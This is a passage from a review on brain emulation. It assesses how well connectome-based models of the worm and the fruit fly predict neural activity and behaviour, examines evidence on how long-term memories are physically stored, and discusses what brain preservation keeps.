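Specifying whose brain the recordings come from resolves much of the disagreement. Researchers need recordings from some living brains, because they can't learn how a synapse's size relates to its function from dead brains alone. Whether an emulation also needs recordings from the person it copies depends on how much that person's brain differs from others in ways that its structure and molecules don't show. So far, the evidence that structure and molecules are enough is good for synaptic sign (whether a synapse excites or inhibits), encouraging but incomplete for synaptic strength, and thin for excitability and the rules of learning. Molecular labels could add the most for those last two, but researchers have tested them least there.

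## What wiring-based models of worms and flies predict

When a small animal's wiring has been fully mapped, researchers can test how much structure reveals about function by building a model from the wiring and checking its predictions against living animals. Most of these tests have used the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

### Signals in the worm that its wiring does not predict

Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, the field still has no accepted emulation of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that wiring-based models could reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, but that researchers had no standard way to judge whether a model was faithful.

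Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in living worms. They added two proteins to the worms' neurons. One activated the neuron when light hit it, and the other glowed more brightly when the neuron's calcium level rose, a sign of activity. They held each worm still, stimulated a single neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the others' responses. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron produced a response in the other that was reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test.

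They then stimulated the same neurons in a model built from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, its sign from gene activity, and its timing from common assumptions. They needed to simulate this because a signal can reach a neuron through several others, so the number of direct synapses between two neurons doesn't predict the whole response.

The model had some success. Pairs that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly in the worm. But its overall agreement with the measurements was poor, as shown by a score called R²:

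R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The worm model scored below 0, even after the researchers scaled its output to fit the data as well as possible.

Wrong connection strengths and signs could have caused the errors, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measured responses, using only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that could not properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals that travel outside synapses. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, but still not well. Chemical signals outside the synapses therefore explain part of the mismatch.

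The neuron RID shows how such a signal can bypass the wiring. RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. A modeller who knew which cells made which peptides and receptors could have suspected these links, so this case is evidence against relying on wiring alone, but not against using wiring with molecular labels.

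In a wider search, the researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only through such signals. Some responses took less than a second, so a model can't treat every peptide as a slow background change. Peptides may act more slowly in larger brains, where they have farther to drift.

The engineered worms crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, so their neural signals may also have been abnormal. Responses to the same stimulus varied between trials and between animals. The wiring model could have failed partly because it described each neuron too simply. But some of the mismatch between wiring and signals doesn't depend on the model, because in many pairs of neurons joined by synapses, stimulating one neuron produced no response in the other.

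Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons' activity would rise and fall together in an unstimulated worm. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the wiring model did somewhat better. The measured responses gave the best predictions, especially when the researchers simulated activity starting in a particular six neurons. These responses came from other worms, so recordings from many animals can provide information about a typical worm that is missing from its wiring diagram.

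Later models have used the atlas as a check. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its developers stimulated the model's neurons one at a time and compared the results with the same part of the atlas. Without stimulation, the model's forward-crawling neurons settled at higher activity than its reversing neurons, in line with another study's finding that the worm's network favours forward movement. The model covers only a small part of the nervous system, so its goal is more modest than emulating the worm.

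*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) used a simulation based on the worm's wiring to group neurons that act together. These groups differed from the six communities of neurons other researchers had found in the atlas. The comparison is rough because the two analyses did not cover exactly the same neurons, but the simulation also left out signals that travel outside synapses, which the atlas captures.

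### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fly's brain is far larger than the worm's, but wiring-based models have better predicted how some of its circuits behave. The FlyWire map, published in 2024, covers the brain of one adult female, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model from an earlier version of the map with 127,400 neurons.

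Every neuron in the model is the same integrate-and-fire unit. Two equations describe its voltage v and its synaptic input g:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When another neuron spikes, g changes by 0.275 millivolts (mV) for each synapse between the two. The change is positive if software has predicted from the images that the sending neuron is excitatory, and negative if it is inhibitory. The neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV, so an input has to raise its voltage by 7 mV. According to the equations, one spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by at most 4.3 mV, too little to make it fire. Two such spikes arriving together would raise it by 8.7 mV, so the neuron fires.

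The researchers took the other electrical values from earlier work on flies and tuned only the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so the researchers had fitted the model to one fact about feeding before using it to predict others.

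Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. These predictions cover only two behaviours, extending the proboscis to feed and grooming the antennae. The researchers picked feeding because the scanned brain contains both the taste neurons at the start of the circuit and the motor neurons at the end. They used grooming as a separate check. The 91% figure therefore does not measure how accurately the model would predict courtship, sleep or flight.

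One experiment tested most of the 164 predictions. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and recorded whether the proboscis extended. They also activated the same neurons in the model and compared whether MN9 fired with whether the flies extended the proboscis.

| | Proboscis extended in the fly | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 | 1 |
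| Model predicted that MN9 would not fire | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The stronger evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it picked out did cause extension. Its accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

Some of those predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. When researchers activated them in living flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water.

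The model was also tested on the grooming circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Based on these counts alone, both groups should activate it. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the model let the second group activate the grooming neuron too, which suggests that inhibition normally limits the second group's effect. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

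To check that the predictions depended on the fly's wiring, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. This rules out the possibility that almost any network of the same size would have produced the result. The control is still fairly weak, because shuffling breaks every pathway at once.

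The model's results depended much more on whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory than on their exact strengths. Raising or lowering the strength of every synapse by 30% left accuracy at 85% or more, provided the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate. But when they treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The same change raised the false positive rate from 1% to 16% in the experiment with 106 types of neuron.

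The model's failures also suggest what the wiring leaves out. Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron has no ongoing activity to suppress. In living flies, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps because Phantom suppresses another neuron that was inhibiting the feeding circuit. The model missed this effect. It also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which living flies need to start feeding. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides made flies behave as if Usnea had been silenced, so Usnea probably signals through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

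### Training the values that the wiring leaves open

Lappalainen and colleagues handled the missing values differently. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from detailed reconstructions of small regions and repeated it in a regular pattern across the eye, so the model represents a typical fly rather than any particular one.

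The researchers fixed which neurons connected, how many synapses each connection had, and whether it excited or inhibited. They still had to estimate 734 values: a response time and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the wiring, they would have had to estimate more than a million. They set the values by training the model to work out how objects were moving in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

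The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values, then compared the simulated neurons' behaviour with 26 published studies of living flies. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responded more to increases or decreases in light. They also predicted that T4 and T5 neurons would detect the direction of motion, and that the neurons feeding into them would not.

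Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Versions with the right wiring but random values predicted responses to light and dark well, but not responses to direction. Versions that included only which types of neuron connected, without the detailed connections between individual cells, predicted activity poorly even after training. Giving all excitatory neurons one set of properties and all inhibitory neurons another made the model about as bad as one with random values. Shiu and colleagues' identical neurons worked for feeding and grooming, but this result suggests they might not work for vision.

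Good performance on the training task did not guarantee the right mechanism. In a living fly, the neuron T4c responds to upward motion. T4c preferred upward motion in some of the trained versions, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The average error on the video task was 5.297 for the upward versions and 5.316 for the downward ones, a difference of less than 0.4%. Versions with the correct T4c response also had the correct responses in two neurons that feed into it, so a recording from one type of neuron could have ruled out many wrong versions.

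The method requires researchers to know what a circuit does so that they can choose a training task. That is reasonable for motion detection in flies, which biologists have studied for decades. Choosing a task would be much harder for a patch of human cortex that helps with speech, planning and memory.

### The Eon fly and its missing nerve cord

A model of the brain alone can't explain how a fly walks. The motor neurons for its legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and the FlyWire map does not include that cord. Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the earlier maps were "kind of disembodied".

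Newer maps let researchers follow a path from a sensory neuron to a leg motor neuron within a single animal. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes BANC, a connectome of the brain and nerve cord of one adult female fly. A connectome of the male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант (*Troitsky Variant*).

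The embodied fly that Eon Systems announced in March 2026 used the older map, which covers only the brain. Eon says it built the fly from existing parts. Lappalainen and colleagues' model predicts the activity of the visual system, and Eon feeds this activity into Shiu and colleagues' model of the brain. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Shiu now works at Eon.

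Eon's own contribution was to connect these parts in a loop, so that the body's movements change what the model senses. The brain's wiring and the body's shape come from measurements, but Eon's engineers acknowledge that nobody has traced the fly's motor neurons all the way to its muscles in this data. *Troitsky Variant* reports that Eon instead designed the conversion from neural activity to forces at the joints, and trained part of it.

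This makes the video hard to interpret. Suppose a controller has already learned to walk realistically on six legs, and the brain model only tells it when to start and which way to turn. The walk would look just as realistic if a person gave those commands with a joystick. To find out how much the brain model contributes, researchers would need a full description of the conversion and a comparison with the same model after its wiring is shuffled.

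Eon had not published a peer-reviewed account of the combined system by the autumn of 2026. A writer for The Verge criticised the lack of a methods description and independent verification. Eon's announcements also mentioned an accuracy of 95%, which *Troitsky Variant* could not find in Shiu and colleagues' paper. The paper reports 91% accuracy for the brain model's predictions about feeding and grooming, not for the behaviour of the embodied fly.

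### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a response, *The digital sphinx* (2026), which describes a simulated fly body controlled through the wiring of a worm. The group randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons. It then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, and rewarded the network for matching the movements of real walking flies.

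The simulated fly walked realistically, with normal joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring could not have contained instructions for walking like a fly. The trained network must have learned to turn the worm model's changing activity into steps.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton said that researchers "need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work". Her group showed that a model with the wrong brain can move realistically. This doesn't show that Eon's fly works the same way, because Eon used a fly's wiring and a different conversion.

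The journal *eLife* published three reviews alongside *The digital sphinx*, and the reviewers found weaknesses in it too. Brunton's group suggested that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, but did not test this. One reviewer asked for that control and for another with the worm's wiring shuffled. Two reviewers pointed out that a worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, which the trained network might have adapted for walking. If so, the worm's wiring did contribute to the walking, and a task without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight, might have been harder to do with that wiring.

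A reviewer also asked how the group would have known that its model was meaningless if it had put a fly's brain in the middle. The group could not have known this from the way the model walked.

### Running a brain and nerve cord without training

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built an untrained network from the BANC connectome, keeping the neuron settings published by Shiu and colleagues. The network has 172,433 units, about 6,400 of which are labeled as non-neuronal cells in the map. They tested it both on its own and inside the NeuroMechFly body.

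The researchers ran 15 tests on the network alone, based on pathways with known roles in living flies. Before each test, they wrote down what would count as success. They also repeated each test on a rewired network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners. To pass, a pathway had to work in the original network and fail in the rewired one.

Seven of the 15 passed fully. Sugar activated the feeding motor neuron, for example, and bitter taste suppressed it. Neurons that detect a looming object activated the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump. As a rough rule, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses onto its target.

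In the model, the giant fibre failed to activate the motor neuron that powers the jump. It supplies only 13 synapses to that neuron, or 0.5% of the neuron's input. In a living fly, gap junctions also carry the signal, but the connectome does not record them. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for these junctions, the motor neuron responded. Some other pathways worked only when the researchers gave every neuron a low level of background activity, which is present in a living brain but missing from the wiring diagram.

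In the tests with a body, the simulated flies had to find odour sources in nine walled arenas. The researchers simulated 20 flies, each with different random inputs and starting conditions, and counted how many of the 32 sources each one reached.

| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired, with the same number and signs of connections | 5.80 (18%) |
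| Measured wiring, with the mushroom body disabled | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain that handles smells and learning. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached only 2% of the sources, so the flies were not just following a fixed path that happened to work. This model is much better evidence than the digital sphinx that the fly's wiring matters, because it had a rewired control, which did badly.

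The researchers still had to write the rules that connected the network to the body. The firing of the leg motor neurons set the fly's steps, but the mushroom body's output neurons also directly adjusted how sharply it turned. The researchers chose the turning rule because biologists already knew that those neurons signal whether a smell is attractive. So part of the steering came from this prior knowledge, not from the wiring that leads to the legs.

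One of the pathways that passed the test of which neurons respond still turned the simulated body the wrong way. Activating a steering neuron called DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side, as the test required. But stronger drive on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

The model's response to smells also needed correcting. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which store associations with odours. In the untrained model, it activated 68% of them, and they kept firing after the smell had gone. Different smells produced almost the same pattern. This may be partly because the software that predicted the neurons' transmitters labelled two neurons as excitatory when they normally inhibit the Kenyon cells.

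When the researchers reduced the output of one class of excitatory neuron in the model to 15% of its original strength, smells activated a median of 6.8% of the Kenyon cells. They chose this reduction by comparing the model with recordings from living flies, so the wiring alone was not enough to set it.

The correction made learning more specific to the trained smell. When Minnick and colleagues paired a smell with a simulated dopamine signal, the synapses that normally led the fly towards that smell became weaker, and it began to avoid it. Without the correction, training with one smell weakened the response to an unrelated smell just as much. In the corrected model, with training at full strength, the response to the unrelated smell fell only 28% as much as the response to the trained one. A model can therefore find its way to a smell without being able to learn about that smell in particular.

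### Stronger tests than realistic movement

Realistic movement shows that the whole system, including any trained or hand-written parts, can produce that movement, but not which part is responsible. Walking is an especially weak test because simple circuits can produce a rhythm. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a circuit of just 148 neurons is enough for walking in a published fly simulation, but not in living flies. Movement is better evidence when the model fails after researchers rewire its brain but leave the body and the conversion unchanged.

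A stronger test uses stimuli that played no part in building the model. Shiu and colleagues' prediction about the Ir94e neurons is a good example because it was correct even though it contradicted the expected answer. Measuring the activity of individual neurons makes the test harder to pass by accident. The upward and downward versions of Lappalainen and colleagues' model did almost equally well on the video task, but a single recording from T4c would distinguish them.

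Silencing neurons is a more direct test of whether a model works for the right reasons, and Shiu and colleagues did this in flies drinking water. Their model predicted that silencing any of six types of neuron would make the flies less likely to extend their proboscis, and for five of them it did. The model predicted little or no effect for five other types, and was right about all of them except Usnea. Nine correct predictions out of 11 is encouraging, but the experiment covers one simple response, and most of the brain's neurons have little to do with it.

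None of these tests shows that a model has copied an individual. The experiments used different flies from the one scanned, so even perfect agreement would support only a species-generic emulation. To test an individual emulation, researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, then give their scans to modellers who did not know which smell each had learned to avoid. If the models avoided the right smells more often than chance would explain, the scans must have preserved the habit, and the modellers must have read it correctly.

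Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly learned after they had built it, so the result tests a rule for learning rather than whether a scan can recover what an animal had already learned. Their method might also miss an existing habit, because it works out a connection's strength from its number of synapses. If a fly learned to avoid a smell by weakening synapses without losing any, the count would stay the same, and the model would still walk towards the smell.

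## Where a person's long-term memories are stored

A scan can capture a memory only if it records whatever learning changed in the brain. This applies to a fly's learned avoidance of a smell as well as to a person's memory of a childhood address or ability to ride a bicycle. Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that holds a memory an engram. To emulate an individual, researchers would need to know what engrams consist of and whether preserved tissue still contains them.

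### Memories that outlast electrical silence

In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until they can safely stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity disappears. Patients still have their long-term memories afterwards. Very deep anaesthesia can also silence the cortex temporarily without erasing them. A memory stored only as ongoing firing would be lost during the silence, so long-term memories must depend on something that lasts when neurons stop firing and can shape their firing when it resumes.

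Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) write in *What are memories made of?* that a memory needs new proteins to stabilise it only for a limited time. A drug that blocks protein production disrupts a memory if the animal receives it during training or shortly afterwards, but does not affect recall if given six or more days later.

Molecules keep moving in a patient cooled for surgery, so surgery does not show whether a brain could survive a complete stop in that motion. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus a third of a millimetre thick. They soaked the slices in cryoprotectant (a kind of antifreeze) and cooled them to −196°C, which turned the water in them to glass instead of ice. They rewarmed the slices after up to a week. Rapid stimulation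 then strengthened one well-studied set of synapses to 138% of their starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance. The mechanism for learning had survived, but the experiment did not test whether a memory formed before the cooling would survive too.

These results suggest that long-term memory is structural, in a broad sense that includes the arrangement of molecules, but they do not show that it is stored in the synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that chilling makes dendritic spines disappear from mature hippocampal neurons, and that the spines return to the same places on rewarming. If this also happens in patients chilled for surgery, the positions of the spines cannot be the only record of a memory. A brain chilled before fixation might also lack connections that it would have regained on rewarming.

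### The synaptic view

Most neuroscientists think learning stores a memory by changing which synapses exist and how strong they are. Suppose one neuron fires in response to a smell and connects to another that triggers fear. The fear neuron fires when its input reaches 5, but the connection supplies only 2. A shock delivered with the smell makes both neurons fire together, and the connection strengthens to 6. From then on, the smell alone triggers fear.

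A connectome would show this change if the smell neuron had grown new synapses onto the fear neuron, but not if the existing ones had gained receptors.

In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested the synaptic view by erasing synaptic changes. They trained mice to balance on a rotating rod and gave them an engineered protein that collected in recently enlarged spines in the motor cortex. Light made the protein shrink those spines, and the mice lost much of their new skill. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different task did not have this effect. This is better evidence for the synaptic view than observing that synapses grow during learning, because that growth could be a side effect of learning.

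In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) write that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive proof is still missing.

### Switching on a memory with light

*How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* describes a 2012 experiment in which Xu Liu and colleagues reactivated the cells that had been active while a mouse learned. They engineered mice whose active neurons would make a channel protein that opens in blue light, but only when the mice were not receiving the drug doxycycline. The researchers withdrew the drug, then gave the mice foot shocks in a box. Neurons in the dentate gyrus that were active during the shocks made the channel, so light could later make the same cells fire. The mice froze in fear when the researchers switched on the light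 in a different box, where the mice had not been shocked.

A later experiment used the same idea to recover a memory that mice had forgotten. Mice, like people, lose most memories from infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that researchers shocked 17-day-old mice in one box and labelled the active cells. At 63 days old, the mice spent 12 minutes in a new box while a blue light that activated the labelled cells went on and off every three minutes. They froze much more when the light was on. The light did not make other mice freeze if they had visited the first box without being shocked, even though they had just as many labelled cells, so activating that many cells was not enough to cause fear. The result suggests that a brain can contain memories its owner cannot recall, so a scan might capture memories the person could not have reported.

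Another experiment raised doubts about whether storing a memory requires stronger synapses. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a drug immediately after the shocks to block protein production. The drug apparently prevented the usual strengthening of synapses, and the mice later showed no fear of the box. But the mice froze when light activated the labelled cells. Ryan's group concluded that strengthening is needed to retrieve the memory normally but not to store it, and proposed that the pattern of connections between the cells stores it.

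*Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* disputes this interpretation. In other experiments, animals recovered a lost memory after a reminder, or after a second dose of a protein blocker just before the test. The drug may therefore have made the memory hard to retrieve unless the animal was in the same state as when it formed the memory. On either interpretation, a memory can survive without the usual synaptic strengthening, so a scan that measured only synaptic strength might miss some of the information it needs.

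There is also evidence that synapses control access to a memory. *Optogenetics* describes mice that had an early form of Alzheimer's disease and had lost a memory. When researchers used light to strengthen the synapses leading to the labelled cells, both the number of spines and the memory recovered.

All these experiments give stronger evidence that memories are stored in particular groups of cells than in any particular part of a cell, because light activates a whole neuron, including its synapses and the molecules inside it. Freezing is also a crude measure of memory, because a mouse could feel afraid without remembering anything about the box.

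The group of cells that holds a memory may change over time. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* describes a debate between neuroscientists who study stable synapses and those who study representational drift, a gradual change in the set of neurons that are active when an animal repeats an action or perceives the same thing again. Drift makes it harder to tell which cells hold a memory, but it does not prevent a scan from capturing the memory's physical basis at one moment.

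### Memory in a neuron's excitability

Learning can also alter a neuron's ion channels so that it fires more easily. In the earlier example, the smell would trigger fear if the fear neuron's threshold fell from 5 to 2, even if no synapse changed. The connectome would then look the same before and after the training.

However, every other input with a strength of 2 would also trigger fear, because lowering a neuron's threshold changes its response to all its inputs, while strengthening a synapse changes its response to only one. A neuron with 10,000 synapses can have 10,000 different strengths but only one overall threshold, so excitability can store far less detail. Changing the channels on a single dendritic branch would be more selective, but still less selective than changing one synapse.

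Excitability might matter more for recalling a memory than for storing its content. *Optogenetics* cites work on Alzheimer's disease in which closing potassium channels on engram cells brought back a lost memory. An emulation with the right synapses but the wrong channels could therefore contain a person's memories but be unable to recall them.

### Memory in molecules inside the cell

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that synapses are poorly suited to storing the facts that animals need. A desert ant can walk straight home after wandering in search of food, so it must keep track of its distance and direction from the nest. A computer would store each quantity as a number that it could retrieve for later calculations. Gallistel sees no clear way for a synapse's strength to do this, because the strength mixes the effects of many past events and determines only how strongly one cell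 drives another. He thinks a molecule inside the neuron, such as a chain resembling RNA, could store numbers more directly.

Such a chain would have ample capacity. RNA has four kinds of unit, so a stretch of ten units has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, which is 20 bits. That is about four times the 4.7 bits that the size of a synapse is estimated to store. But capacity is not evidence that neurons use RNA this way. Gallistel's proposal would also need a mechanism by which spikes could write a number into a molecule and later read it quickly enough to guide behaviour. Artificial neural networks can represent quantities across many connection strengths, so an animal's use of numbers does not by itself rule out synaptic storage.

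Gallistel's best evidence comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. If a puff of air hits an animal's eye a fixed time after a signal, the animal learns to blink just before the puff, and its Purkinje cells learn to pause their firing at about that time. The usual explanation is that the signal activates other cells at various delays, and learning changes the synapses from the cells active at the right moment. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues tried to rule this out in ferrets. They directly stimulated the fibres leading to the Purkinje cells, which removed the varied delays, and used a drug to block inhibition from nearby cells. The Purkinje cells still learned correctly timed pauses.

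The researchers concluded that each cell has its own timing mechanism. If they are right, a model that stored only the strength of each synapse would lose this memory. But the cell need not store the length of the delay as a number, because receptors that trigger slow chemical reactions could produce it. A model could represent these receptors with a few variables per cell or synapse.

The evidence from sea slugs is more controversial. Repeated shocks to the tail sensitise a slug of the genus *Aplysia*, so that a light touch makes it withdraw its siphon (a breathing tube) for longer than usual. In 2018, David Glanzman, who co-wrote the 2019 review of synaptic memory, and his colleagues reported that injecting untrained slugs with RNA from the nervous systems of sensitised ones had the same effect. The effect disappeared when they blocked DNA methylation, a chemical change to DNA that influences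 which genes are active.

Sensitisation is a general increase in responsiveness, so the RNA may have made the slugs' neurons more excitable without carrying any record of what had happened. The RNA did make sensory neurons in a dish more excitable. A more convincing experiment would transfer something specific, such as a learned preference for one smell over another.

*Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* considers DNA methylation and similar chemical marks, called epigenetic marks, as another mechanism that could help memories last. Smythies (2015), in *Off the beaten track*, reviews more speculative proposals, some involving the cell's internal scaffolding. Each possibility would require something different from a scan:

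| What holds the memory | Would a map of wiring alone show it? | What else the scan would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses gained or lost | Yes | Nothing |
| Strength of existing synapses | No | Synapse size and, probably, receptors |
| Excitability | No | The type, amount and location of ion channels in each neuron |
| Timing inside a cell | No | The receptors and signalling molecules that set the delay |
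| Epigenetic marks | No | Marks on each neuron's DNA and the proteins around it |
| RNA or a similar molecule | No | The sequence or state of the molecules in each neuron |

These mechanisms may work together. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that several could hold the same information, so a memory might survive damage to one of them. This would also help a modeller. If a molecule inside the cell maintained the size of a synapse, the modeller might be able to infer the memory from the size, even if the molecule were unreadable. The worst case for emulation would be a molecular store that leaves no visible trace until the person recalls the memory.

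### What neuroscientists believe

In *What is memory?* (2016), Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues claimed there was a "clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store engrams. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim with an online survey between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on engrams and related topics, and people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 respondents, 33 came from the first group (a response rate of 12.1%) and 279 from the second (7.3%). Only 230 finished the survey.

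Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details. They were more divided about whether anyone could read a memory from a static record of the brain, even one that included its molecules. Of the respondents, 45.6% agreed that this would be possible in principle for at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

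The survey also asked about a brain successfully preserved with aldehydes and cold. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that it would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. A harder task was to create an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median probability for this was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of its species, and 62% if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells.

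Respondents thought a working emulation was about as likely as decoding a few memories, which is odd because the emulation should need much more information. One possible explanation is that researchers have to interpret a memory to decode it, but could run an emulation without doing so. The answers may also have been rough guesses, since some respondents described their views as "wild speculation" in their comments.

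Respondents did not agree on how much detail is needed. A majority thought atomic detail was unnecessary, but a majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. So even scientists who favour the synaptic view may not think a wiring map is enough, since a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors.

Experts on engrams gave a median probability of 30% that memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, compared with 50% for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The survey is useful evidence that neuroscientists disagree, but weak evidence about who is right, because more than nine in ten of those invited did not respond and nobody has yet done the experiment they were asked to predict. Two of the researchers who ran it also work for organisations involved in brain preservation,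 the European Biostasis Foundation and Apex Neuroscience.

### What preservation keeps and what it changes

The method in the survey, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, has two stages. Technicians first pump aldehydes such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to link neighbouring proteins together, which stops decay and holds the tissue in place. The technicians then slowly add cryoprotectant and cool the brain until it turns to glass. Without the aldehydes, the cryoprotectant tends to draw water out of the brain and distort it so badly that its neurons may be impossible to trace.

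The Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize for preserving a mammal's connectome, examined a pig brain treated in this way. Its *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes electron microscopy at an almost randomly chosen location in each of four tissue sections, and in several other regions. The synapses generally looked well preserved. The samples were a tiny part of the brain, and the judges were checking whether they could trace its neurons, not whether its receptors or ion channels were intact.

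Preservation stops all brain activity and erases the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes. Losing those differences is probably harmless, because a modeller can set ion concentrations from typical values. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect proteins, fats and nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) to stay largely in place. If they do, many of the other proposed forms of memory storage could survive too, although a scanner might be unable to read them.

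Aldehydes can also change the tissue's shape. In 2020, Hiromi Tamada and colleagues compared chemically fixed mouse spines with spines preserved by rapid freezing. The spine heads had the same volume, but the necks were more than 30% thinner in the frozen tissue. Modellers could therefore still estimate a synapse's strength from head size, but might misjudge how well the neck carries its signal. They could correct this error if it were the same in every spine, but not if it varied unpredictably.

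Molecules can also become harder to detect during storage. In liquid fixative, some proteins gradually lose the ability to bind the antibodies used to label them. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by soaking fixed brains in cryoprotectant and storing them below freezing. CT scans showed that the cryoprotectant took about nine months to spread through a whole human brain. When the researchers first tried the method on small samples from a dog's brain, they did not allow enough time for it to spread, and ice damaged the white matter. A slower procedure preserved the fine structure in samples from a second dog. Some of the researchers work at Apex Neuroscience, which runs a brain bank.

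German and colleagues vitrified their slices without aldehydes, which avoided the chemical links that aldehydes form between proteins. But in *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) judged that nobody had shown aldehyde-free vitrification could preserve the fine structure of a whole mammalian brain.

### The minutes after death

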